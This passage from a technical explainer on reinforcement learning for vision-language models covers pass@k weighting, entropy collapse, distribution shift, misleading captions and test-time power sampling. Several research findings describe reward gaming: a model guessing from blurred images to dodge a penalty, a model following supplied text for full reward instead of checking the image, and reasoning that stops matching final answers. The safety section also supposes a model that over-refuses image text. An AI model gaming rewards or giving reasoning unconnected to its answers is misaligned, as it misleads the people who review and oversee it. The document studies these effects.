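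Calibrating 44,000 prompts with 100 answers each would require 4.4 million answers, although a developer can generate them once and reuse them. The resulting ranks are approximate. For 100 samples, the team bounds the error at 0.14 with 95% probability, and an error of that size would change $e^{10u}$ by a factor of about four.

The method also needs care with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward, because the transformation would have no effect. All correct answers to a question have the same calibrated reward in this case, as do all wrong ones, so GRPO's normalisation produces the same advantages for any increasing $\Phi$.

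### Weighting questions for pass@k or a vote

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, avoid this problem by changing the weight of each update instead of the reward. If one answer is correct with probability $p$, then the chance that at least one of $N$ is correct, and its gradient, are

$$\tilde{p} = 1-(1-p)^N, \qquad \nabla_\theta\, \tilde{p} = N(1-p)^{N-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

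With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, standard RL estimates $\nabla_\theta\, p$, so training for pass@$N$ multiplies this gradient by $N(1-p)^{N-1}$.

For majority voting, they count the correct answer as the winner if it receives at least $k$ of $N$ votes. This gives

$$\tilde{p} \approx \sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i}, \qquad \frac{d\tilde{p}}{dp} = N\binom{N-1}{k-1}p^{k-1}(1-p)^{N-k}$$

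In RL, the threshold $k$ comes from the rollouts. If the most common rival answer has a share $\hat{q}$ of the group, $k$ is $N\hat{q}$ rounded down, plus one. The table compares the weights for pass@8 and for a vote over nine answers with a threshold of five.

| Success probability $p$ | Weight for pass@8 | Weight for the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
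| 0.6 | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | below 0.00001 | 0.04 |

Pass@8 training concentrates on hard questions, because the model nearly always solves the others at least once in eight attempts. Training for a vote, where the most common answer wins, concentrates on questions where the correct answer is close to winning. If the wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer needs a smaller share of the votes to win, so harder questions gain weight.

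To combine this with GRPO, the software normalises the advantages as usual, then multiplies each answer's clipped term by the weight. In the sales chart example, two of eight rollouts are correct, so the estimate of $p$ is 0.25 and the pass@8 weight is 1.07. A group with no correct answer gets the maximum weight of 8, but the model still learns nothing from it.

Large weights also make training noisier, and on hard questions the variance of the pass@$N$ gradient grows with $N^2$. Dividing every weight by the batch average keeps the updates at a normal size while preserving the ratios between the questions' weights.

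Ousherovitch and Tewari tested the idea on mathematics problems with Mistral-7B, a text-only model. In supervised fine-tuning, training for pass@64 raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered single-answer accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%. In RL, standard GRPO scored 8.27% with one answer and 35.80% with 32, and training for pass@16 raised the 32-answer score to 40.00%. When 16 answers were put to a vote, the model trained for four votes scored 23.0%, the model trained for eight scored 20.9%, and standard GRPO scored 19.2%. The standard errors for voting are nearly two points, so it isn't clear that training for four votes is better than training for eight.

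Training for several answers may also improve single answers. The RL model trained for pass@4 beat standard GRPO even when each gave only one answer. Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest that the model found more correct answers during training and so had more to learn from. In a separate test on 100 questions, they fine-tuned one model for pass@16 and another in the ordinary way, then trained both with standard GRPO. The first scored 5.56% with one answer and the second 4.06%. This fits the earlier problem of groups with nothing to compare, but all these accuracies are low, and a stronger starting model would waste fewer groups to begin with.

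For best-of-$N$, the weight is $N$ times the $(N-1)$th power of the share of answers with a lower reward. This is essentially the factor in *InfAlign*. The only best-of-$N$ experiment here involved protein sequences, and neither paper tested a VLM.

### Whether RL narrows the range of answers

Both methods would matter most if standard RL reduced variety that repeated sampling could use. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after RL with up to 1,024 answers per question. To estimate pass@k, they sampled $n$ answers, counted the $c$ correct ones and calculated

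$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one. For example, if two of 16 answers are correct, pass@8 is 77%.

RL-trained models did better when one answer was sampled, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of sampled answers, $k$, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version at $k = 128$. The table tracks a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model.

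| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement in single answers came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. The Omni-MATH test set has 821 questions, so the total loss is about 43 questions.

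In the same experiments, RL didn't always narrow the range. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, using the 150-step model for GRPO. On MATH500, all six trained models had a higher pass@256 than the starting model. On the Omni-MATH test, three of the six did, by at most 0.6 points. The loss seems to depend on the length of training as well as on the questions.

For the visual experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on Geometry3K and tested it on MathVista and MathVision. They removed the multiple-choice questions, since eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time. As in the text experiments, the original model solved more questions than the trained one at large $k$. They also read the reasoning for eight of the hardest questions with correct final answers. For both the original and the trained model, seven of the eight had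 at least one correct line of reasoning, so guessing doesn't explain most of these successes. The evidence on VLMs is thin, because it covers one model and one training set, and the team published curves without exact values.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) later found the opposite in a VLM called Ariadne, which was trained to find routes through mazes. Before RL, the model solved no mazes with at least five steps and two turns, even with 512 attempts. RL increased the longest route it could solve from two steps to about six and raised its success rate on two-turn mazes to about 10%.

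A model that solves a maze once in 1,000 attempts would still fail all 512 attempts 60% of the time, so zero successes doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve the maze. But a score of zero across a whole set of mazes makes even that success rate unlikely. The results may differ because pretraining covers school mathematics far better than it covers mazes. RL on mathematics may mostly select among methods the model already has, while RL on short mazes can gradually teach it to solve longer ones.

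*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a more specific account, in which RL helps when the model's most common answer is correct and hurts when the correct answer is present but rare. This is plausible under GRPO because when correct answers are rare, most sampled groups contain none, so the reward seldom reinforces them. Meanwhile, updates from other questions change the same weights and can make the common wrong answer more likely.

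The paper recommends listing the questions that the starting model solved and the trained model doesn't, because an average score can hide them. If RL training leads the model to solve 100 new questions but fail 40 it used to solve, the score shows only a net gain of 60.

### How training reduces entropy

Much of this narrowing comes with a fall in entropy, the usual measure of how spread out the policy's predictions are:

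$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$$

The sum runs over possible next tokens $v$. With two equally likely tokens, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06.

RL lowers entropy even when several methods are correct. Suppose the policy answers the sales chart question by reading the numbers printed above the bars 30% of the time and by comparing the bars' heights 10% of the time. Both methods give the right year, and the other 60% of answers are wrong. If the software treats these as three options and updates their scores directly, the average push on each score is the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.4, so the push is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for reading the numbers and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for comparing heights.

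The more common method gains three times as fast, becomes even more common, and gains faster still. On a chart with no printed numbers, the model may then rarely try the method it needs. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) describes the same trade-off across questions. Training makes the model solve some questions more often, but on others it can concentrate probability on wrong reasoning.

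*EEPO* (2025) reports that entropy dropped steeply within the first few steps of a GRPO run on text mathematics, even though the objective included a term that rewards entropy. Accuracy rose on test questions from the same dataset as the training questions but fell on AMC23, a set of competition problems.

VLMs may behave differently from text-only models. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Geometry3K to study GRPO and describes entropy collapse as especially common in text-only reasoning. In multimodal reasoning, it more often found unstable training and sudden drops in performance. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) nevertheless treats collapse as a critical problem for multimodal RL. Its method uses entropy and reward to sort rollouts into groups for stability, correction and exploration, and discards those it classes as noise. A developer training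 a VLM therefore has to watch for both swings and falls in entropy.

Low entropy explains only part of the loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, which on AMC23 meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Raising the temperature makes every uncertain choice more random, so it can't selectively restore the comparison of bar heights.

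In the same study, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-answer accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but each step then needed four times as many answers.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) lists other remedies. Some methods update only the high-entropy tokens where the reasoning branches, others train for pass@k directly, and another raises GRPO's upper clipping limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can rise only from 0.01 to 0.012 before clipping stops its gradient. A higher limit lets rare but useful tokens gain probability faster.

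### Temperature, truncation and length

Training and testing often use different sampling settings, even when the system returns only one answer. In their comparison of RL algorithms, Yue and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, but their standard test settings were a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. They found that the starting text model became less accurate at temperatures above 1.0, while the RL-trained model's accuracy stayed fairly stable.

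Lower entropy would explain that stability. If a model has two possible next tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raises a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.66, but from 0.99 only to 0.9995. A policy with few uncertain choices therefore changes less when a developer adjusts the temperature. That is convenient for single answers, but a higher temperature also adds less variety for a vote or best-of-$N$.

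Truncation can make a rare solution impossible to sample. Suppose top-p is 0.95, and one token has a probability of 0.94 and the alternative 0.06. The sampler keeps both, because the first alone falls short of 0.95. If RL raises the first token's probability to 0.96, the sampler drops the alternative and will never choose it, however many attempts are made. Some of the solutions that RL-trained models appear to lose may therefore still have some probability in the model but fall below the cut-off.

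A shorter length limit can also change which policy is better. Suppose policy C solves 70% of questions within 4,000 tokens, but 40% of its answers take more than 2,000. Policy D solves 60% and always finishes within 2,000. Training with a 4,000-token limit favours C. If the deployed system stops at 2,000 tokens and C's long answers are as accurate as its short ones, C scores 42% and D still scores 60%. Raising the limit is less risky, but a policy that has learned to finish early may not use the extra tokens.

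No controlled study appears to have trained the same VLM under several temperatures or length limits and tested every combination of training and inference settings. Individual results, such as MIRL's scores under greedy decoding, don't show whether training at a lower temperature would have worked better.

If the deployed model samples at a low temperature, matching that temperature during training makes the answers in each group more alike, so more groups may have no differences in reward to learn from. It is usually easier to match the length limit, keep a higher temperature for exploration, and test checkpoints under the deployed settings.

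### When one answer is enough

If the deployed system samples one answer at the training temperature, with the same truncation and length limit, there is no decoding mismatch. With $N = 1$, the pass@$N$ weight is 1 for every question, so the method becomes ordinary RL. Differences in settings also matter little if nearly all of the policy's choices are close to certain.

A drop in pass@256 doesn't affect users if the system shows them a single answer. It also matters little if the system samples 256 answers but can't tell which are correct. This is the case for many open-ended requests about images, where no rule can check the answer.

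When to stop training also depends on how answers will be sampled. In the Omni-MATH run, the model after 450 steps is the best of the four versions for a single answer. For a system that can make 256 attempts and check each one, the untrained model is slightly better than the model after 150 steps and 5.2 points better than the model after 450. A developer who saves several versions during training can choose between them without another training run by testing each with the number of answers, scorer and sampling settings that will be used in deployment.

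## Testing on images and questions that training did not cover

A model can do well in tests that use the deployed sampling settings and still fail on users' images and questions if these differ from the training data. Testing on questions from the training dataset won't show this problem, because they have the same image style, wording and rules as the questions the model trained on.

### Changing one thing at a time

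A developer can measure the effect of a shift by making a second version of a set of test questions that differs in one respect, then testing the model on both versions before and after RL. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Clean charts | Photographed charts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| After RL | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Gain from RL | 15 points | 8 points | |

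The trained model is still the better one to deploy because it scores higher on photographs, but only about half of its gain carried over to them. A developer who tested only the trained model would see a 17-point loss and might blame RL for all of it, even though the starting model also lost 10 points.

The second version can differ in several ways.

| Change | How to make it | What to hold fixed |
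|---|---|---|
| Image style | Redraw the same data with other software | Data, question and answer |
| Corruption | Add blur, noise or compression at several strengths | Details that a person can still read |
| Resolution or frames | Shrink the image or drop video frames | Question and answer |
| Wording | Rephrase the question | Meaning and answer |
| Misleading caption | Add a sentence that supports a wrong answer | Image and question |
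| Task rules | Change a stated rule and recompute the answer | Image |
| Domain | Use images from another field | The skill required, as far as possible |

A change of domain alters many things at once, so it can reveal a problem without identifying the cause.

The prompt and the scoring also have to stay the same. RealWorldQA has over 700 images of everyday scenes, many taken from vehicles, with one question each. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 68.6 on it for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any RL. Zhang and colleagues report 59.4 for the same model in the MIRL experiments. Both teams used greedy decoding, so the nine-point difference, which is larger than many of the gains papers attribute to RL, probably comes from their prompts and scoring.

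### Removing or swapping the image

A model can improve on a visual benchmark by getting better at guessing from the text. A developer can test for this reliance on text, called a language prior, by asking each question again without the image. Suppose RL raises accuracy from 50% to 60% with the image and from 30% to 42% without it. The gain is at least as large without the image, so better guessing could explain all of the improvement. A difficulty filter that favours guessable questions makes this outcome more likely.

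Zhang and colleagues used the same test to discard every question that the model could answer without the image. They then measured whether image-dependent descriptions led to more correct answers.

A missing image is an unusual input, and the model may respond to it oddly. Swapping the image avoids this problem. In the sales chart example, the developer keeps the question and supplies a similar chart in which sales peaked in 2021. A model that reads the chart will answer 2021, while one that relies on its language prior will still answer 2019.

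### New rules, card colours and cities

The best-known evidence that RL gains persist when inputs differ from the training data comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B until it could follow the required format, then trained one copy further with supervised fine-tuning and another with PPO, using equal compute.

In one task, a card game, the model sees four cards and has to combine their values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For example, with a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, the model can use 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 under the training rule. Under the test rule that sum is 27, so the model needs a different equation, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4. To test a purely visual change, the team trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones.

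The other task was navigating through street photographs. The model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. In the visual test, it trained on routes in New York and then navigated in other cities.

| Test | Before further training | After more fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, new directions (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
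| Cards, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved all four scores and the model's ability to recognise the cards, while further fine-tuning made all of them worse.

The size of these differences needs careful interpretation. The fine-tuned model's navigation score of 2.5% suggests that it kept giving compass directions, which would be wrong whatever the image contained. In that case, it failed to follow the new rule but may still have understood the scene. The three scores for other cities match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18, so that test may be very small. Even after RL, the model solved only one in seven card problems under the new values.

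Supervised fine-tuning also did worse than RL on the card images under the training rule. Chu and colleagues tried ten more runs, varying the learning rate and which parts of the model were trained, and none improved as RL did. They suspect that the loss concentrated on the reasoning tokens, which greatly outnumber the tokens that name the cards. If so, fine-tuning that gave the card names more weight might generalise better.

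The RL model also got feedback from a checker after each attempt and could try again, which many VLM training runs don't allow. In the text-only card game with new values, RL improved accuracy by 0.48 points with one check and by 5.99 points with ten, for the same training compute. A GRPO run that scores single answers might therefore generalise less well.

RL's success also depended on the starting model. Without prior fine-tuning, RL failed on the text-only card game because the model wrote long, unstructured answers that the checker couldn't score. RL also couldn't restore performance under new rules when it started from a model that had been fine-tuned too much.

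Better data may narrow the gap between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to improve generalisation. It also cites earlier work in which relatively small models reasoned better after fine-tuning on another model's answers than after RL.

### Easy questions and hard questions

Users may also ask much easier or harder questions than the training set contains. In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared RL with fine-tuning on long written reasoning (long chain-of-thought, or CoT, fine-tuning). According to the paper's 2025 version, they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and sorted questions from five benchmarks into five levels of difficulty.

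Long-CoT fine-tuning helped with hard questions but made answers wordier and lowered accuracy on easy ones. RL improved accuracy at every difficulty level and kept answers shorter, but on the hardest questions it helped less than fine-tuning did.

Average accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions. If fine-tuning raises accuracy by 10 points on hard questions and lowers it by 5 points on easy ones, the average rises by 2.5 points on an even mix. For users whose questions are 80% easy, the average falls by 2 points.

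Chen and colleagues also tried to get both benefits by running the two methods in sequence, alternating them, moving gradually from one to the other, mixing the data, and merging separately trained models. In each combination, more of one benefit meant less of the other. The gains from Cascade RL's two stages did add up, but its first stage trained on preference pairs, which differs from training a model to copy long reasoning.

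### When a higher average hides a loss

RL can raise a model's average over several benchmarks while lowering its score on one of them. For MIRL, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DAPO on a broad set of visual reasoning questions. With eight rollouts per question, the average over six benchmarks rose from 54.81 to 66.27, but the RealWorldQA score fell from 59.40 to 55.49. With 16 rollouts, the RealWorldQA score was 58.78, still slightly below the starting model's.

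A four-point drop on 700 questions means 28 fewer correct answers. If RL fixed 50 answers and broke 78, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so the choice of questions alone probably wouldn't explain the drop. Differences between training runs add uncertainty. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* that changing the random seed sometimes mattered more than changing the training data.

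Zhao and colleagues also tested five published models that other teams built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using RL. The spatial column below averages results on five sets of questions about counting, position and distance. MMBench covers general visual understanding, and V*-Bench tests fine detail.

| Model | Spatial average | MMBench | V*-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.4 | 86.4 | 78.5 |
| SpaceR | 71.6 | 86.7 | 59.2 |
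| Video-R1 | 68.7 | 85.8 | 54.5 |
| Vision-R1 | 69.2 | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 72.3 | 86.4 | 63.4 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 71.3 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

None of the five models beats the starting model on the spatial average, although some do on individual sets. On V*-Bench, three lose 15 to 24 points. RL may not have caused every loss, because the models also differ in their data and other training. Vision-R1, for example, went through supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning before RL.

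Some of the loss comes from the reasoning the models write before answering. Zhao and colleagues suppressed this reasoning by inserting a short, empty piece of reasoning in its place. On a set of about 310 multi-step spatial questions, this raised SpaceR from 54.4% to 60.5% and ViGoRL-Spatial from 56.0% to 61.2%, matching the starting model. On V*-Bench, it raised SpaceR by only three points and lowered Video-R1 by almost six. The V*-Bench losses therefore seem to come from changes to the models' weights, which still affect the answers when the models skip the reasoning.

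### Misleading captions

Users sometimes describe an image wrongly, and a useful model should notice. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a caption that supported a wrong answer. For example, they would show a lamp above a table, claim in the caption that it was not above the table, and ask whether it was. Accuracy dropped substantially across the five RL-trained models.

An uninformative caption, "This is an image", made little difference, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. A correct caption raised accuracy. Adding a warning that the caption might be wrong raised accuracy when the caption was wrong but lowered it when the caption was correct, which suggests that the model wasn't checking the caption against the image.

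Allowing the models to answer "I'm not sure" didn't help either. With a misleading caption, they chose that option 0.3% to 9.9% of the time, and average accuracy fell by a further 0.4 to 3.6 points. The probability the models gave the correct option on the original question also only moderately predicted whether they would still get it right, with a score of 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

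The closed models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy than the open ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. They still made similar mistakes. In one case, a closed model reinterpreted a cooler as a bucket, which made the image fit the caption. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in current open RL training and isn't inherent in the task. The results support the claim that it isn't inherent in the task, but they can't isolate the effect of RL training, because the closed models also differ from the open ones in size, pretraining and data.

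### What changed during RL

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and tested it at intervals to see what RL itself does. They used about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty. In some runs they added 2,100 geometry problems.

During training, accuracy rose on both ordinary questions and questions with misleading text. A model trained in the usual way still did much worse when the caption was wrong, but the results don't suggest that RL created this weakness. The same pattern appeared in InternVL3-8B and in a spatial reasoning model fine-tuned from it.

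Another run reduced the problem by including captions in training. Each question had a 40% chance of coming with extra text, split equally among correct captions, wrong captions, correct openings to the reasoning and wrong openings. The correct text matters because a model that saw only wrong captions could learn to reject whatever a caption claimed. After this training, the model was almost as accurate with misleading captions as without them. The training helped less when the wrong text was the start of the model's own reasoning.

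However, in all three sets of runs, the final answer generally matched the written reasoning less often as training went on, even on ordinary questions. These checkpoints differ from the starting model only by GRPO training, so this is better evidence of harm from RL than the comparison between published models.

### Reasoning that does not match the answer

In one example, a model reasoned that a room had one curtain but then chose the correct option, two. A reward based only on the answer gives full credit for this, so accuracy can keep rising while the reasoning matches the model's answer less often.

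Zhao and colleagues used a text model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each answer matched the conclusion of its reasoning. On the five spatial sets, this judge and two others all agreed in 89% to 94% of cases. The check can't establish that the reasoning caused the answer, because a model could select an answer early and then generate reasoning to support it.

In a more direct test, the team started the model's reasoning with a false statement about the image and let the model continue. For VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the probability of the correct option fell close to zero. Adding "but" after the false statement restored much of the lost probability, so the models could still find the right answer.

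SpaceR more often kept the correct answer, even when its reasoning supported the wrong one. In general, the models that best resisted the false statement had the least consistent reasoning. A developer who chooses a model for its accuracy on this test may therefore get one whose reasoning reviewers can't rely on.

Rewarding consistency as well as correctness kept the model's answers in agreement with its reasoning. But when the team combined this reward with the training on captions and reasoning openings, the model learned to follow the supplied text, which earned full reward whenever the text was correct, instead of checking it against the image.

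*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports a stronger link between reasoning and answers. On a test that looks for descriptions of objects that aren't in the image, reasoning without such errors almost always led to an answer without them. The test measures whether errors carry over from the reasoning to the answer, but it doesn't cover cases where a model reasons wrongly and then chooses the right option.

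### Attention to the image during long reasoning

*Seeing Through the Chain* also reports that multimodal reasoning models pay much less attention to visual tokens than the non-reasoning models they came from. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) varied how long a single model reasoned by changing its internal state as it generated text. When the model reasoned for longer, its attention shifted from the image towards the user's instructions.

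The share of attention that goes to the image can fall without the model losing information about it. Suppose an image takes 1,024 tokens and the question takes 20. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the image would get 98% of it at first and 34% after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, just because there is more text. The model may also need the image less because its reasoning already includes the relevant details.

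A better test is to supply the image again late in the reasoning. If accuracy improves, the model had lost information it needed. The survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that works this way, Take-along Visual Conditioning, which keeps image information available at important stages of the reasoning and removes redundant visual tokens to limit the extra computation.

If length is the main cause, RL may do less harm than long-CoT fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that long-CoT fine-tuning made answers wordier, while RL favoured shorter ones. A developer who combines the two methods should measure attention and accuracy after each stage.

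### Learning when to ask for a sharper image

Resolution is an unusual input shift because a model can learn to request a sharper image. *VisionThink* trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to start with a lower-resolution image that uses a quarter of the normal visual tokens, then either answer directly or request the original.

The reward needed careful design. With no penalty for requests, the model learned to ask for the original every time. When a correct answer that used the original lost 0.1, the model stopped asking, because it could sometimes guess correctly from the blurred image. The final version compares the two choices within each group of rollouts:

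$$r = \frac{C_{\text{direct}}}{C_{\text{direct}} + C_{\text{high}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{direct}}$ is the number of correct direct answers, and $C_{\text{high}}$ is the number of correct answers after a request. If $r$ is below 0.2, the reward for direct answers is reduced by 0.1. Otherwise, the reward for requests is reduced by 0.1. For example, if one direct answer and nine answers after a request are correct, $r$ is 0.1, so the direct answer is penalized as a probable guess.

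Yang and colleagues compared this model with one fine-tuned on examples from GPT-4o, half of which included a request for the original image. The scores in the table are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before either kind of training, and they indicate how much each benchmark depends on resolution.

| Benchmark | Score, full image | Score, quarter of the tokens | Requests after RL | Requests after fine-tuning |
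|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 79.8 | 62.9 | 79.1% | 95.1% |
| OCRBench | 81.5 | 68.8 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| DocVQA | 95.1 | 94.3 | 6.5% | 14.1% |
| RealWorldQA | 68.6 | 68.8 | 29.9% | 62.1% |
| POPE | 86.7 | 82.8 | 9.5% | 37.8% |

The RL model requested the original image most often on ChartQA and OCRBench, where using the smaller image reduces accuracy the most. The fine-tuned model requested it for 62.1% of RealWorldQA questions, although the smaller image didn't lower the starting model's score there. The RL model also requested it more often on RealWorldQA than on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, even though resolution matters more on POPE.

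The small image uses 25% as many visual tokens as the full image, and a request adds the full image to the small one. Average token use, as a percentage of the full image's, is therefore 25% plus the request rate, so the method saves tokens only if the request rate is below 75%. On ChartQA, the RL model used 104% of the full-image number and the fine-tuned model used 120%. On DocVQA, the RL model used 32%.

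The comparison doesn't show that RL is always better at teaching a model when to request a sharper image. The RL reward penalised unnecessary requests, while the fine-tuning examples taught the model to ask half the time. Yang and colleagues also don't report the fine-tuned model's accuracy, so its extra requests may have helped on some questions. A sharper copy can't fix a creased or badly lit original, so a developer would need to check what the model does when that copy is also hard to read.

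### Harmful requests in images

Developers can test safety training with the same before-and-after comparison. If training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests only in text, the model may not refuse them when they appear in an image. MM-RLHF's reported 60% safety improvement doesn't measure transfer from text to images, because the MM-RLHF training data already included images.

To measure transfer, a developer needs refusal rates for equivalent requests in text and in images, before and after training. Suppose training raises refusals from 80% to 98% for text but only from 60% to 63% for images. Most of the improvement hasn't carried over to images, and the gap between the two has widened from 20 percentage points to 35.

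RL for a purpose other than safety, such as solving visual maths problems, can also change how often a model refuses. Developers should therefore run the safety test after every later training stage, even one that uses no safety data.

The test set also needs harmless requests in both forms. A model that refuses anything with text in an image would get a perfect score on harmful requests but be useless for reading documents. A model that can't read the image would also appear safe, but only until its reading improved.

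## Spending the compute at inference instead

Developers can also leave a model's weights unchanged and use extra computation on each question to find a better answer. Researchers call this test-time alignment. Jiang and colleagues propose a version for VLMs as an alternative to RL.

### Favouring answers that are likely as a whole

Their method builds on power sampling, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, introduced for text models. It draws a complete answer $y$ with probability proportional to a power of the model's own probability for it:

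$$p_\alpha(y \mid I, q) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid I, q)^\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Power sampling uses no reward or labels, so it helps only if the model's more likely answers tend to be right.

Sampling at a low temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time. In the sales chart example, suppose the model can start by reading the printed labels, which leads to one answer with probability 0.40, or by comparing the bars' heights, which leads to two answers with probability 0.30 each. Greedy decoding starts with the heights, because those two answers have a total probability of 0.60. At a temperature of 0.25, the model starts with the labels only 16% of the time. Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ weights the labels by $0.4^4$ and the heights by $2 \times 0.3^4$, so it starts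 with the labels 61% of the time.

Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on the MATH500 mathematics benchmark and beat it on HumanEval, a coding test outside the area of GRPO's training. But power sampling also makes common mistakes more likely. If the model has a 60% chance of giving one wrong answer and a 40% chance of giving the right one, power sampling lowers the chance of the right answer to 16%.

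### Rewriting part of a draft

Drawing directly from the power distribution would require a sum over every possible answer. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm avoids this by revising a draft. The software picks a random position in draft $y$, regenerates everything after it to get $y'$, and keeps the new version with probability

$$A(y, y') = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')\,q(y \mid y')}{p(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

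Here $p$ is the target weight, such as $\pi_\theta(y)^\alpha$, and $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the draft is $y$. The unknown sum appears in both $p(y')$ and $p(y)$, so it cancels. The $q$ terms correct for the model proposing some rewrites more often than others.

If the model writes its proposals at a temperature of 1, the fraction simplifies to $(\pi_\theta(y')/\pi_\theta(y))^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha = 4$, the software always keeps a rewrite that is more likely than the draft, and keeps one that is half as likely 12.5% of the time. Accepting some less likely rewrites helps the process move on from a draft that small changes can't improve. Jiang and colleagues instead generate proposals at a temperature of 0.25, so most of them are fairly likely.

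The full version builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten rewrites after adding each block. A typical MathVista answer of 216 tokens spans two blocks, so the software regenerates about half the text 20 times, or roughly 2,300 tokens in total. A check against the image, described next, runs the model twice for every token and raises the total to about 4,500. The measured average was 5,665.

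### Checking words against the image

Power sampling can strengthen a language prior along with everything else. To counter this, Jiang and colleagues run a second copy of the generation with the visual tokens masked. For each token they divide the probability with the image by the probability without it, which gives a ratio $r_t$. If $r_t$ is 1 or more, the token's probability stays the same. If it is below 1, they multiply the probability by a weight that, leaving out two tiny smoothing constants, equals

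$$s(r_t) = \left(\frac{2r_t}{1+r_t}\right)^{\beta}$$

with $\beta = 2$. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 with the image and 0.4 without it. Then $r_t$ is 0.5 and the weight is 0.44. The power of 4 applies to this weight too, so a single such token cuts the whole answer's weight to about 4% of what it would have been.

As with the MIRL score for descriptions, a confident misreading can still pass this check.

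The target includes two other terms. The first lowers the weight of answers in which the model's predictions have high entropy, because correct answers tended to have lower entropy. It sums entropy over the tokens, so it also favours short answers. The second rewards length up to a limit but discounts repeated phrases, which discourages stopping early and looping.

### Borrowing a plan

To reduce the number of rewritten tokens, Jiang and colleagues first collected plans for solving questions. They took 34,000 questions about images from an existing dataset and had Qwen3-VL-8B search for sequences of steps that led to the known answers. The seven types of step include breaking up the problem, detecting objects and checking earlier results. The team kept the most reliable plan for each of 24,000 questions.

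For each new question, the software retrieves the most similar stored questions and takes a majority vote on each step of their plans. The VLM then writes one step at a time, and the software rewrites only the two latest steps. If the plan has at most one step of real work, the software ignores the plan and uses the full version.

The method needs no weight updates, but it does need labelled questions, and the plans that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses come from a newer, stronger model.

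### What the scores support

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ThinkLite-VL-7B is the best of the four RL-trained versions with scores on all five benchmarks.

| Method | Average | MMMU | MMStar | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision |
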